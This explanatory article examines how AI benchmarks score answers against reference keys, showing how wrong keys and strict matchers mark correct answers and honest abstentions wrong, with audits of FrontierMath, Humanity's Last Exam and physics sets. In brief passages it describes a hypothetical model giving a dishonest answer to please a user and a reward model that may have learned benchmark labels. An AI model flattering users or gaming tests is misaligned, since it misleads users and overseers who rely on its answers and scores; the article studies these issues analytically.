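# How scoring AI answers against a reference punishes correct disagreement and honest uncertainty

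## How scoring against a reference answer works

Reference-matching evaluation tests AI systems by comparing their responses with answers prepared in advance. Researchers use it mostly on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a test, called a benchmark, has a list of questions, a reference answer for each (together, the answer key), and a matcher, which is the rule, program or second model used to decide whether a response agrees with its reference. The score is the average of the matcher's results. Companies publish these scores with new models, and developers also use them to train models and choose between versions.

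Scoring against a reference answer measures agreement with the reference, which people treat as correctness. The two usually coincide. They differ when a response corrects a mistaken reference, words a right answer in an unforeseen way, improves on what the reference's writer had in mind, or admits to not knowing. Such a response can score no better than an error, even if a careful reader would value it.

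### One question from start to finish

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. One example question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst". For each question, one annotator wrote the question and answer, a second answered it without seeing the first answer, and the team kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

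A model under test then writes a response, and the matcher, here a ChatGPT model with grading instructions, compares it with the reference. A response that names Weghorst and adds the minutes of his goals is correct. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. A response that names Weghorst but adds an unsure guess that van Dijk scored too is also incorrect, because the instructions count a contradiction as an error even when the model hedges it. "I don't know" gets a separate grade, "not attempted".

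Last comes the average. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and left 1.0% unattempted; the simplest headline figure keeps only the 38.2. In symbols, for N questions,

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(q_i, r_i, c_i)$$

where q is the question, r the reference, c the response and m the matcher's verdict. Under binary grading m is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, abstention included. Some matchers return fractions. What actually happened on the pitch does not appear in the formula, and for the most part it reaches the score only through r.

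### Why use references at all

Having people judge every response is slow, and the work starts again with each new model. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues described this problem in *BLEU* (2002), a paper on machine translation, where human evaluations could take months while developers wanted to check the effect of daily changes. They proposed collecting human translations once and comparing each later system's output with them. Rerunning the comparison takes almost no effort, and a fixed rule always gives the same output the same score.

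A reference also makes the grader harder to charm. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had the model DeepSeek-V3 grade answers to mathematics problems in two ways: judging correctness unaided, and checking agreement with a reference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true grades and 0 is what chance would give, it reached 0.72 unaided and 0.98 with the reference. On harder questions in natural language, over 80% of the errors that frontier judges made without a reference were wrong answers they let through. (These were ordinary responses. The study did not test responses written to fool the matcher.)

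### The main matchers

A matcher has to find the answer in the response and then compare it with the reference, as *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) points out. Matchers differ mostly in how they make the comparison.

Exact match asks whether the two strings are identical, usually after removing capitals, articles and punctuation. Word overlap gives partial credit. Its simplest form is token F1, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula, twice the number of shared words over the total number of words in both texts:

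$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|c \cap r|}{|c| + |r|}$$

BLEU scores a translation by counting the sequences of one to four words it shares with one or more human translations, and lowers the score if the translation is too short. It also limits the credit for repeated words. If a translation is just "the" seven times and the reference contains "the" twice, its single-word score is 2/7 rather than 7/7. *ROUGE* (2004) scores summaries similarly, by counting the word sequences and word pairs they share with human-written summaries.

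Some matchers compare meaning. They use a language model to turn words or sentences into lists of numbers, which are closer together when the meanings are more similar, and then measure the distance between them. BERTScore is a common example. Matchers for mathematics can check symbolic equivalence, which lets them recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, but this method does badly on answers that aren't mathematical. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the Math-Verify program on responses of which half were correct. Its verdicts were right 85.6% of the time for numbers but 51.6% for free text, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

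In programming benchmarks, the reference is less visible. SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from a real software project. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports in its survey of benchmarks that the model's patch counts as correct if it passes unit tests. Programmers wrote those tests around a human fix, so the tests reflect the choices made in that fix.

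Finally, a model judge can read the question, the reference and the response, and decide whether the response agrees with the reference. The best judges in the VerifyBench test were right about 96% of the time, against 67% for Math-Verify across all answer types. The older methods are still in use, however. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses exact match, token F1, BLEU, ROUGE and embedding similarity alongside two model judges.

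### What the score takes for granted

Chandak and colleagues describe the evaluator's problem in terms of sets. A question Q has a set of correct answers, A<sub>Q</sub>, and one would like to know whether the response belongs to it. For most questions nobody can list the whole set. The matcher therefore tests something narrower, whether the response is equivalent to the one member that somebody stored. For the narrow test to stand in for the broad one, four things have to be true:

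1. The reference is right.
2. The reference covers every acceptable answer.
3. No answer is better than the reference.
4. A response must commit to one answer.

An invented question is enough to break all of them. Why did the footbridge at Tarn close in 1974? The reference is "flood damage".

Suppose first that the annotator misread the town records, and the bridge actually closed because its cables had rusted, a year before the flood. A model that answers "rusted cables" correctly disagrees with the reference and scores 0, while a model that repeats the annotator's mistake scores 1. This is worse than a question that doesn't distinguish the two models, because it ranks them in the wrong order. Real answer keys contain such errors. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have a fault of some kind.

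*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced true references with false ones and instructed thirteen judge models to grade by the reference they were given. Many judges' own knowledge interfered with their grading, most often by leading them to reject responses that matched the false reference. On science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's verdicts followed the reference only 49.8% of the time, down from 98.5% with true ones. GPT-5's verdicts still followed it 95.3% of the time. Half of the test cases paired the false reference with the true answer, so GPT-5 must have marked the true answer wrong in at least nine out of ten of those cases, as the instructions required. A judge that follows such instructions more closely therefore reproduces more of the reference's mistakes.

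Now suppose that the reference is right and a flood did close the bridge. Exact match and token F1, ignoring articles, give these scores:

| Response | True? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood damage | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Storm damage | No | 0 | 0.5 |
| High water broke a pier | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| The March flood cracked its eastern pier | Yes, with more detail | 0 | 0.25 |
| I don't know | Makes no claim | 0 | 0 |

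"High water broke a pier" is marked wrong because the reference does not cover every wording. This is a grader error, because the response and the reference are both correct and the matcher does not detect that they match. A model judge would probably mark the response correct.

A judge is less help to the response that identifies the March flood and describes what it broke. Even if the judge accepts this better answer, it can only score the same as the two-word one, because agreeing with the reference already earns full marks. If the extra detail goes beyond what the annotator knew, a strict judge may even mark it as contradicting the reference.

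"I don't know" fails the requirement to commit. It scores 0 under exact match, the same as "storm damage", and scores lower than "storm damage" under token F1, although only "storm damage" would mislead anyone. Exact match also rejects a hedge such as "probably a flood, but I'm not certain", while a lenient judge gives it the same 1 as an unhedged answer. Neither method gives credit for expressing doubt, and a guess always has some chance of matching, so guessing is the better way for a model to score points.

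### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

A benchmark that rewards guessing may reward dishonesty, but saying so conflates three properties that a model can have separately.

Accuracy means being right. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. For example, 75% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 75% confidence are correct. Honesty means saying what one believes, with the confidence one has.

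In the footbridge example, the true answer is "flood damage". Model A answers "storm damage" because an unreliable local history led it to believe a storm was to blame, so its answer is honest but inaccurate. Model B holds the same false belief, but it answers "flood damage" to please a user who has remarked that it must have been the flood. That answer is dishonest, but it scores 1 because it is accurate. Model C answers "flood damage, 60% sure" and is well calibrated, since it is right six times in ten over many answers of this kind. Model D is right equally often but always claims to be certain. A matcher that checks only the answer gives C and D the same score.

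People disagree about whether language models believe anything, so measuring a model's honesty requires a working definition. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided it answers related questions consistently. They then pressure the model and check whether its statement departs from that belief. They also measure accuracy on the belief rather than on the statement, so they would count Model B as inaccurate as well as dishonest. This will not always work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that when researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true, its honesty has no operational definition.

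Where the measurement works, accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. Across 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). The second correlation probably reflects how developers tuned those models more than a general effect of scale. Still, it is a good reason not to treat rising accuracy as a sign of growing honesty.

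### Measuring, selecting and training

People use scores to measure a model, choose among models or train one. The same error in matching an answer to the reference causes different harm in each use.

For measurement, a good deal of error is tolerable if it falls evenly across the systems being compared. Papineni and colleagues acknowledged that a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference says "economy of East Asia", but they expected such accidents to cancel out when systems are compared. Their results supported this. Against two references, the better of two human translators scored only 0.2571 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is useless as a grade, but the scores ranked the two humans and three machines in the same order as human judges did.

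The errors can affect some models more than others. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues scored 36 models with rule-based matchers and again with a strong model judge whose verdicts agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B ranked almost 18 places lower on average with the matchers than with the judge, mainly because the matchers missed answers that the judge accepted.

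When people choose models by score, scoring errors that affect some models more than others can change which model they choose. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this happens throughout development, since teams choose data, architectures and algorithms by their effect on benchmark scores. They compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. A team that went by accuracy alone would keep o4-mini, even if nobody on the team wanted a model that guesses.

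In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model produces responses, an automatic check scores them without a person involved, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the check is a match with a reference, the reward depends on the same three inputs as the benchmark score, which are the question, the reference and the response. There is little reason to expect scoring errors to cancel out in training, because the model shifts toward whatever the matcher rewards. If abstaining always earns 0 and guessing sometimes earns 1, the scoring error becomes an incentive to guess. The matcher's accuracy also affects how much the model improves. Yan and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with several matchers, and the more accurate ones produced larger gains. They also report that weak matchers could leave the model worse than before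 training.

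## When the reference answer is wrong

How much a wrong reference costs a model depends on how many references are wrong and on what the model answers when it meets one. The share of items with a wrong reference is the key error rate, *e*. Let *a* be the share of the sound items that the model answers correctly, and *h* the share of the bad items on which its answer reproduces the key's mistake. If the matcher makes no errors of its own, the measured score is

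$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,h$$

Suppose a share *e* of the test items have wrong reference answers. A model that gets a share *a* of the other items right, and matches the wrong reference on a share *h* of the bad ones, scores (1 − *e*)*a* + *eh*. The term *eh* is credit for wrong answers, while right answers to the bad items earn nothing. If the model answers a share *g* of the bad items correctly, its true accuracy is (1 − *e*)*a* + *eg*, and the test understates that by *e*(*g* − *h*). If *h* is larger than *g*, the test overstates the model's accuracy.

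Suppose 20% of the reference answers are wrong. Model A answers correctly on 95% of the items with a correct reference and repeats the reference's mistake on 2% of the rest. Model B answers correctly on 90% and repeats the mistake on 40%. A scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.764 and B scores 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80, so B ranks first. But if A is right on 90% of the items with a wrong reference, its true accuracy is 94%. B's true accuracy is at most 84%, which it reaches only if it is right on every item with a wrong reference where it doesn't repeat the mistake.

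In general B overtakes A when

$$e\,(h_B - h_A) > (1-e)\,(a_A - a_B)$$

which for these two models happens once e passes about 12%. If they reproduced the key's mistakes equally often, the left side would be zero. A would then stay ahead however many references were wrong, and its lead would only shrink. So the level of the scores depends heavily on e, but their order depends on how much h differs from model to model. Few models will reproduce a slip of arithmetic by accident. A popular misconception is much easier to reproduce, and so is an answer key that has leaked into a model's training data.

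The share of a model's marked failures that were correct answers is eg/(1 − S). For model A this is 0.18/0.236, or about 76%. The share grows as models improve, because they make fewer mistakes while the number of wrong references stays the same. The table keeps e at 20% and h at 2%, except in the last row, where h is 0 because the perfect model never repeats a mistake.

| Right on sound items | Right on bad items | True accuracy | Measured score | Marked failures that were right |
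|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 49% | 40.4% | 15% |
| 80% | 75% | 79% | 64.4% | 42% |
| 95% | 90% | 94% | 76.4% | 76% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |

If a fraction e of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model cannot score above 1 − e. Someone who sees only the scores would see progress level off and might well attribute it to hard questions. Even a good key has this effect near the top of the scale. If e is 3%, about the share of faulty questions in SimpleQA, a model that is right 98% of the time on every kind of item and never repeats the key's mistakes scores 95.1%. About 60% of its answers marked wrong are correct.

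*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes an olympiad problem that asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). OpenAI's GPT-5 answered with every pair for which m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), which includes those four and others such as (9, 2), where m² + n² is 85 and mn − 1 is 17. The judge, GPT-5 mini, had instructions to treat the reference as correct, so it marked the fuller answer wrong. The benchmark's original judge, Omni-Judge, accepted it, although two mathematicians found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements they examined between the two judges, excluding cases where the dataset itself was at fault.

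In 11 of 100 disagreements examined about GPT-5's answers, the reference was wrong or incomplete. That 11% is not an estimate of e, because bad references are likely to be more common among disputed answers than in the test as a whole. Estimating e requires an audit of the whole test.

### How many references are wrong

An early audit of this kind examined MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects that was for years the standard measure of general knowledge. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, re-annotated 5,700 of its questions, a set they called MMLU-Redux, and estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. The errors were concentrated in certain subjects, such as virology, where 57% of the questions they examined had one. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, cite this work as showing that label errors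 can be numerous enough to change model rankings.

The recent audits suggest that tests written by leading experts contain more errors than other tests, probably because few people can check questions that few people can answer.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, which is graded as either right or wrong. When Epoch AI first had a random sample reviewed a second time, the reviewers found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review before any new scores. It released the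 corrected version on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, a total of 147, or 42% of the original 350.

The 42% covers errors of every kind. Epoch AI does not separate wrong answers from flawed problem statements, so the figure is best read as a rough upper limit on the error rate of the old version's answer key.

Correcting the benchmark had a large effect on scores. Before the correction, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists the same model at 82.5% on the corrected version. That is a rise from about 145 of 290 problems correct to about 235 of 285. If the model's results on the sound problems did not change, 90 of its 145 original failures became passes and up to 5 more were on problems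 that were deleted. Errors in the test would then account for about two-thirds of the original failures.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, describes an even larger jump, with GPT-5.5 going from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, the hardest problems, and credits most of it to the correction. The correction cannot quite explain all of it. The old score corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 faulty problems and then solved all 12 that Epoch AI repaired, it would have reached only 29 of 41, or 71%. The rest of the rise may come from luck or different settings.

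The older results also show how easily flawed problems can be mistaken for hard ones. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from the time of GPT-5, reported that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once across all available runs. Epoch AI guessed that further runs would level off below 70%. The later audit found no error in 58% of problems. The two figures may be close by coincidence, because some errors would not have changed the answer and those models surely had real gaps. Still, nobody could have told from the plateau how much of it was due to difficulty rather than errors in the problems.

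### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all of them in two stages. In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question, its reference answer and its worked solution. Several strong models also attempted each question eight times, to show where models and references disagreed. In-house experts then decided which items to accept, and passed 668 without changes. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to the items that looked fixable, and experts settled on a final version of each, which produced 1,143 revised items. The researchers could not establish whether the remaining 689 items were valid.

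Fewer than 1,143 references were wrong, since some of the revisions correct only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring. The models' scores allow a better estimate. On the text-only questions whose statement or reference changed, the models gained 30 to 40 percentage points. Over all the text-only questions, six of the seven models with published figures gained 7 to 10 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5. If the whole gain comes from the altered questions, dividing the overall gain by the gain on those questions gives their share of the test. That share is 26% for both Google's Gemini 3 Pro (7.8/29.9) and GPT-5.2 (9.95/38.0), and between 24% and 29% for the other models. So about a quarter of the questions had a fault that Zhai and colleagues could fix and that could affect a score. It is unknown how many of the 689 undecided questions have such a fault.

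One of the wrong references concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the drafts will be accepted on average if the same model does both jobs. The correct answer is exactly 1, because the acceptance rule compares the probabilities that the two models give to each piece, and identical models give identical probabilities. The reference was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips round their numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Scoring against it therefore rewarded models for considering hardware rounding and marked the correct answer wrong.

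Wrong references distort measures of calibration as well as accuracy. Models taking HLE report how confident they are, and the benchmark's calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and their marked accuracy. A model that answers correctly with 95% confidence looks badly overconfident if the reference is wrong. On the altered questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the revision, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 70 to 28. Much of the apparent overconfidence on these questions therefore came from the faulty items.

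Some subjects had more faulty references than others. Among the 1,832 items that did not pass the first stage, reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics references and 38% of the biology and medicine references invalid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they were mostly unable to decide. Two models with the same overall ability but different strengths could therefore lose different numbers of points to faulty references.

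### Re-marking the failures in physics

Experts can also find errors in an answer key by reviewing the model responses that were marked wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for four physics question sets in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a project led from Yale. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions, allowing up to five attempts on two of the sets and one on the others, and kept the 250 questions it never passed. Physics PhD students then read the question, the reference, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI. They recorded a benchmark error if the question or the reference was defective, a grader error if only the matcher was at fault, and a model error otherwise.

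| Question set | Failures audited | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The last three sets draw on existing exercises and exams. Across them, the reviewers attributed 148 of 152 failures to the benchmark or the grader and four to the model. In 91 of the 148 cases, the reference was fine but the matcher rejected an equivalent answer, such as a rope tension written as a different but equal fraction. The other 57 cases had defective questions or references.

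On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, defective questions and references account for nearly all the answers marked wrong. One question describes four stars as two observers see them and asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between a pair of stars. The reference answer is −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, and no arrangement of stars gives that answer. The algebra behind the reference is right, but the last line contains an arithmetic error. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct answer, 2 − √2.

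Other defects make a question unanswerable. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers three options, but gives no distance, speed or timing. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly replied that the information did not determine an answer, but lost the point because the answer key lists 33 nanoseconds.

After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but deleting questions could by itself explain the whole rise. Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 defective questions and tested the model again on the remaining 116. A score of 47.3% on the original 202 questions is about 95.5 right answers. If all of those were among the remaining 116, deleting the other 86 would raise the score to 82%, even if the reviewers had been wrong about every deleted question. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores cover different questions,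 but reply that the model often solved the deleted questions correctly, so they were not simply the ones it could not do.

Auditing only the failures also misses the questions where GPT-5.6-Sol reproduced a wrong reference, because those answers passed and nobody reviewed the questions. The audit therefore leaves the *eh* credit in the formula unchanged. If the reviewers judged well, at least 86 of the 202 HLE-Physics questions, or 43%, are defective. The audit also probably favors GPT-5.6-Sol over the other models, since only GPT-5.6-Sol's failures could get a question deleted.

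Two reviewers labelled each of 196 questions by whether the model, the question or the grader was at fault, and a third settled disagreements. The first two reviewers' labels matched 71% of the time, which is not much for a three-way choice. But most of the disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader. The pairs agreed on whether the model was at fault in 174 cases (89%). Both members of each pair had first read the same AI-generated review, which may explain some of their agreement.

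The best evidence in the study comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory. Experts reviewed every question, whatever the model had answered, and were asked to outline their own approach before reading the reference. They found 30 of the 50 questions defective, repaired 29 and deleted one. With the same grading method before and after these changes, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. A 26-point rise on almost the same questions is hard to attribute to selection. However, only one expert checked each question, and a repair that states a missing assumption may make the question a little easier, although Ansari and colleagues say they avoided this.

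The sixth benchmark, CritPt, also had a large jump, but it provides the least evidence about wrong keys. GPT-5.6-Sol went from 32.3% on 70 challenges to 87.5% on the 54 that the experts had checked and kept. The official references are not public, so the experts worked out their own. The model already scored 82.6% against these before anyone repaired a question. Most of the gap must therefore come from the official references, the official grader or the choice of questions, but it is impossible to tell which because only a total score is available.

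### Finding bad references from patterns of failure

Expert review takes a lot of time, so it would help to know which items to check first. Land and Bikel find suspect items using only a table of which models matched which references. Stronger models match a correct reference more often than weaker ones do. When the reference is wrong, this pattern can reverse, because strong models find the right answer and are marked wrong, while weak models guess and sometimes match the reference by luck.

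Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, turns this into a curve. The version that Land and Bikel use gives the chance that a model of ability θ matches the reference as

$$P(\text{match}) = f + \frac{u-f}{1+\exp(-k(\theta-b))}$$

Here b is the item's difficulty and k is how sharply it separates weak from strong models. The floor f is the chance that a very weak model matches the reference, and the ceiling u is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model does. A hard item has a large b, but if its reference is correct, the ceiling is still near 1 because a strong enough model will answer correctly. If the reference is wrong, the ceiling is near 0.

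Estimating u directly turned out to be unstable, so Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with u fixed at 1 and once with u fixed at 0, and see which fits better. The indicator is the difference between the two average log-likelihoods:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(u=0) - \ell(u=1)$$

On a four-option question with a wrong key, weak models match the key about a quarter of the time and strong models almost never do. A curve that falls from 0.25 to 0 describes this well. A curve that has to rise to 1 can approximate it only if the question's difficulty is set too high for nearly every model, and even then it doesn't account for strong models doing worse than guessing. So Δℓ is positive and the item goes on the list. To keep bad items from distorting the ability scale, Land and Bikel first estimate each model's ability from items that fit the general order, then assess the rest.

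They applied this to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. These were multiple-choice tests and preference tests, in which a model picks the better of several responses. The indicator flagged 874 items. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong label, leaving aside items with no clear best answer. If those items also count as faulty, 81% of all flagged items were faulty, compared with 3% of the others. A much simpler rule, which ranks items by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the reference, reached 91.5% on the top 200. Strong models' disagreement with the reference evidently provides most of the information, and the curves improve on it modestly.

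These precision figures may be too high. Reviewing 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 combine the judgments of several strong models into a verdict on each label. Strong models were therefore used to confirm the results of a method that looks for items on which strong models disagree with the key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 hardly changed the ranking, but this does not rule out mistakes that strong models share. Land and Bikel also note that their method cannot distinguish a wrong key from an item on which weak models answer at random and strong ones all choose the same tempting wrong option. They therefore treat the output as a list of items for people to review.

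The method can also fail in the other direction, because an item looks sound when strong models reproduce the key's mistake. These high-*h* errors do the most to reward wrong answers, and neither this method nor an audit of failures is likely to find them.

Land and Bikel read the flagged items to trace where the errors came from. Some come from benchmarks that assign labels by a faulty mechanical rule. In one item, about business etiquette in Japan, the answer labeled "better" states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors arose when the builders of a new benchmark copied labels from older datasets without rechecking them. Some items have no single best answer. The share of items flagged varies widely within a benchmark. In RM-Bench, a preference test, the indicator flagged 32% of items in the hard chat section and about 2% in the easy mathematics section.

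The study also provides a measurement of h. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, which developers use to score other models' responses during training. It agreed with the label on 78% of preference items with suspect labels, compared with 38% for similar models. If those rates held in the RM-Bench section where 32% of items are suspect, and all the suspect labels were wrong, Skywork's model would gain 0.32 × 0.40, or about 13 points, over similar models by picking the worse response. Land and Bikel think the model may have seen the benchmark labels in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. They could not check because Skywork has not released the training data.

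### Using models to correct the tests of models

All of these audits except MMLU-Redux used AI at some stage. Epoch AI used it to flag problems, Zhai and colleagues used it to look for disagreements and suggest repairs, and the Yale reviewers read its opinion before giving their own. If a model makes a plausible mistake and a reviewer relying on a similar model accepts it, the audit replaces a correct reference with a wrong one. This also raises scores, so higher scores after an audit are not evidence that the audit was right.

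There is evidence against this explanation for most of the changes. Many corrections are easy to verify once someone has pointed out the error, as with the stars and the pair (9, 2). For FrontierMath, the AI-assisted review had flagged about a third of the problems and the final count was 42%, so human reviewers do not seem to have rejected many of the flags. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models, which would be a reason for suspicion if Qwen had done unusually well, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking's gain of 8.2 points was in the middle of the range. Ansari and colleagues note that Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements, and that its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% on the corrected version, close to the Yale figure for a different model.

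Review by people alone has a poor record on the hardest tests. The second reviews of FrontierMath found errors in 5% of a random sample, but the eventual figure for the benchmark was 42%. As the audits found, the answer keys are very likely bad and the scores were very likely too low. The size of the correction is less certain, and it could be off by a lot for the physics sets that lost questions.

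### Whether corrections change the rankings

If all models have a similar h, the formula implies that wrong references lower every model's score but mostly don't change the ranking. The HLE-Verified results are a fair test of this because the seven models come from six companies. All figures are percentages of text-only questions, before and after the revision.

| Model | All questions | Altered questions |
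|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 14.2 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 → 38.2 | 14.2 → 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 7.9 → 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 → 29.0 | 8.3 → 43.1 |

The revision did not change the models' ranking over all questions, except to break a tie. On the altered questions alone, the ranking did change, and GPT-5.2 rose from third to first. The original scores on those questions give a rough estimate of h, but a slightly high one, because in some cases the reference was right and only the question's wording was at fault. These scores range from 8% to 20%, and differences of that size on a quarter of the test can change the gap between two models by a few points. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank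 from 14.1 points to 10.4.

The physics results are similar where wrong references were the main problem. On HLE-Physics, correction didn't change the order of GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On CMT-Benchmark, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was half a point ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol before correction, a margin of one attempt in 200, and three points behind it afterward. The ranking changed most on PHYBench, where GPT-5.6-Sol rose from last of three to first. But the matcher caused most of the errors there, the corrected scores are all within three points of each other, and GPT-5.6-Sol had failed the questions that were deleted.

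FrontierMath should have a stable ranking because its answers were chosen to be nearly impossible to guess, such as very large numbers. A model will rarely match a wrong reference by chance, which keeps h low for every model. The exception would be a model trained on the reference answers. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of the problems and solutions, so Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the problems OpenAI could see with its scores on the rest. The model scored higher on the visible problems in Tiers 1–3 (52% against 42%) and lower on them in Tier 4 (25% against 55%), but neither difference was statistically significant.

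It is hard to establish whether the ranking stayed stable, because Epoch AI's release notes list the corrections without comparing the order of models before and after. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a significant increase in measured ability, with Claude Fable 5 in first place, but Fable 5 was new and has no score on the old version. The claim that rankings stayed similar while scores rose across the board comes second-hand, from Digital Applied, which attributes it to Epoch AI, and from backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts. Both may well be based on the same post, so they are weak evidence of independent confirmation.

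The individual scores broadly fit the claim. Google's AI co-mathematician led GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 both before and after the correction, though its old score came from a run without the usual limits on computation. GPT-5.4 Pro led GPT-5.5 by one problem out of 48 before the correction, but trailed it by five or six out of about 40 afterwards. With so few problems, either lead could be due to chance.

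## When a correct answer fails to match

Correcting every reference would still leave many right answers marked wrong, because the matcher also has to recognize that a response agrees with the reference. PHYBench, one of the question sets in the Yale physics audit, has a problem about three identical balls that touch each other on a smooth surface. A rope around the three, at the height of their centers, holds them together while a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the question asks for the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). The reference is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives

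$$\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}} = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,P}{3\times 6} = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,P}{18}$$

so both are the same tension, about 0.136P. PHYBench's matcher scored the answer at zero.

The matcher uses an edit distance, which counts the changes it takes to turn one expression into another. The score falls as the count rises, so a near miss can earn partial credit. But the count depends on how the expressions are written, not on their value, so a wrong answer can score higher than a right one. The wrong answer √6P/17 is one change away from the reference, while the right answer P/(3√6) is several changes away because its square root is in the denominator and it has a 3 where the reference has an 18.

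This happened often. The reviewers found 13 PHYBench questions defective. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 84 of the other 87, but the matcher accepted only 44 of those solutions. The model had up to five attempts at each question and needed only one to pass. Ansari and colleagues found similar errors in PRISM-Physics, which also grades by rules. In one question about a diver, the response gave the fall time as "≈ 1.43 s" where the reference had an equals sign, and wrote bx/m for (b/m)x. It scored zero, although the reviewer noted that the two answers were identical.

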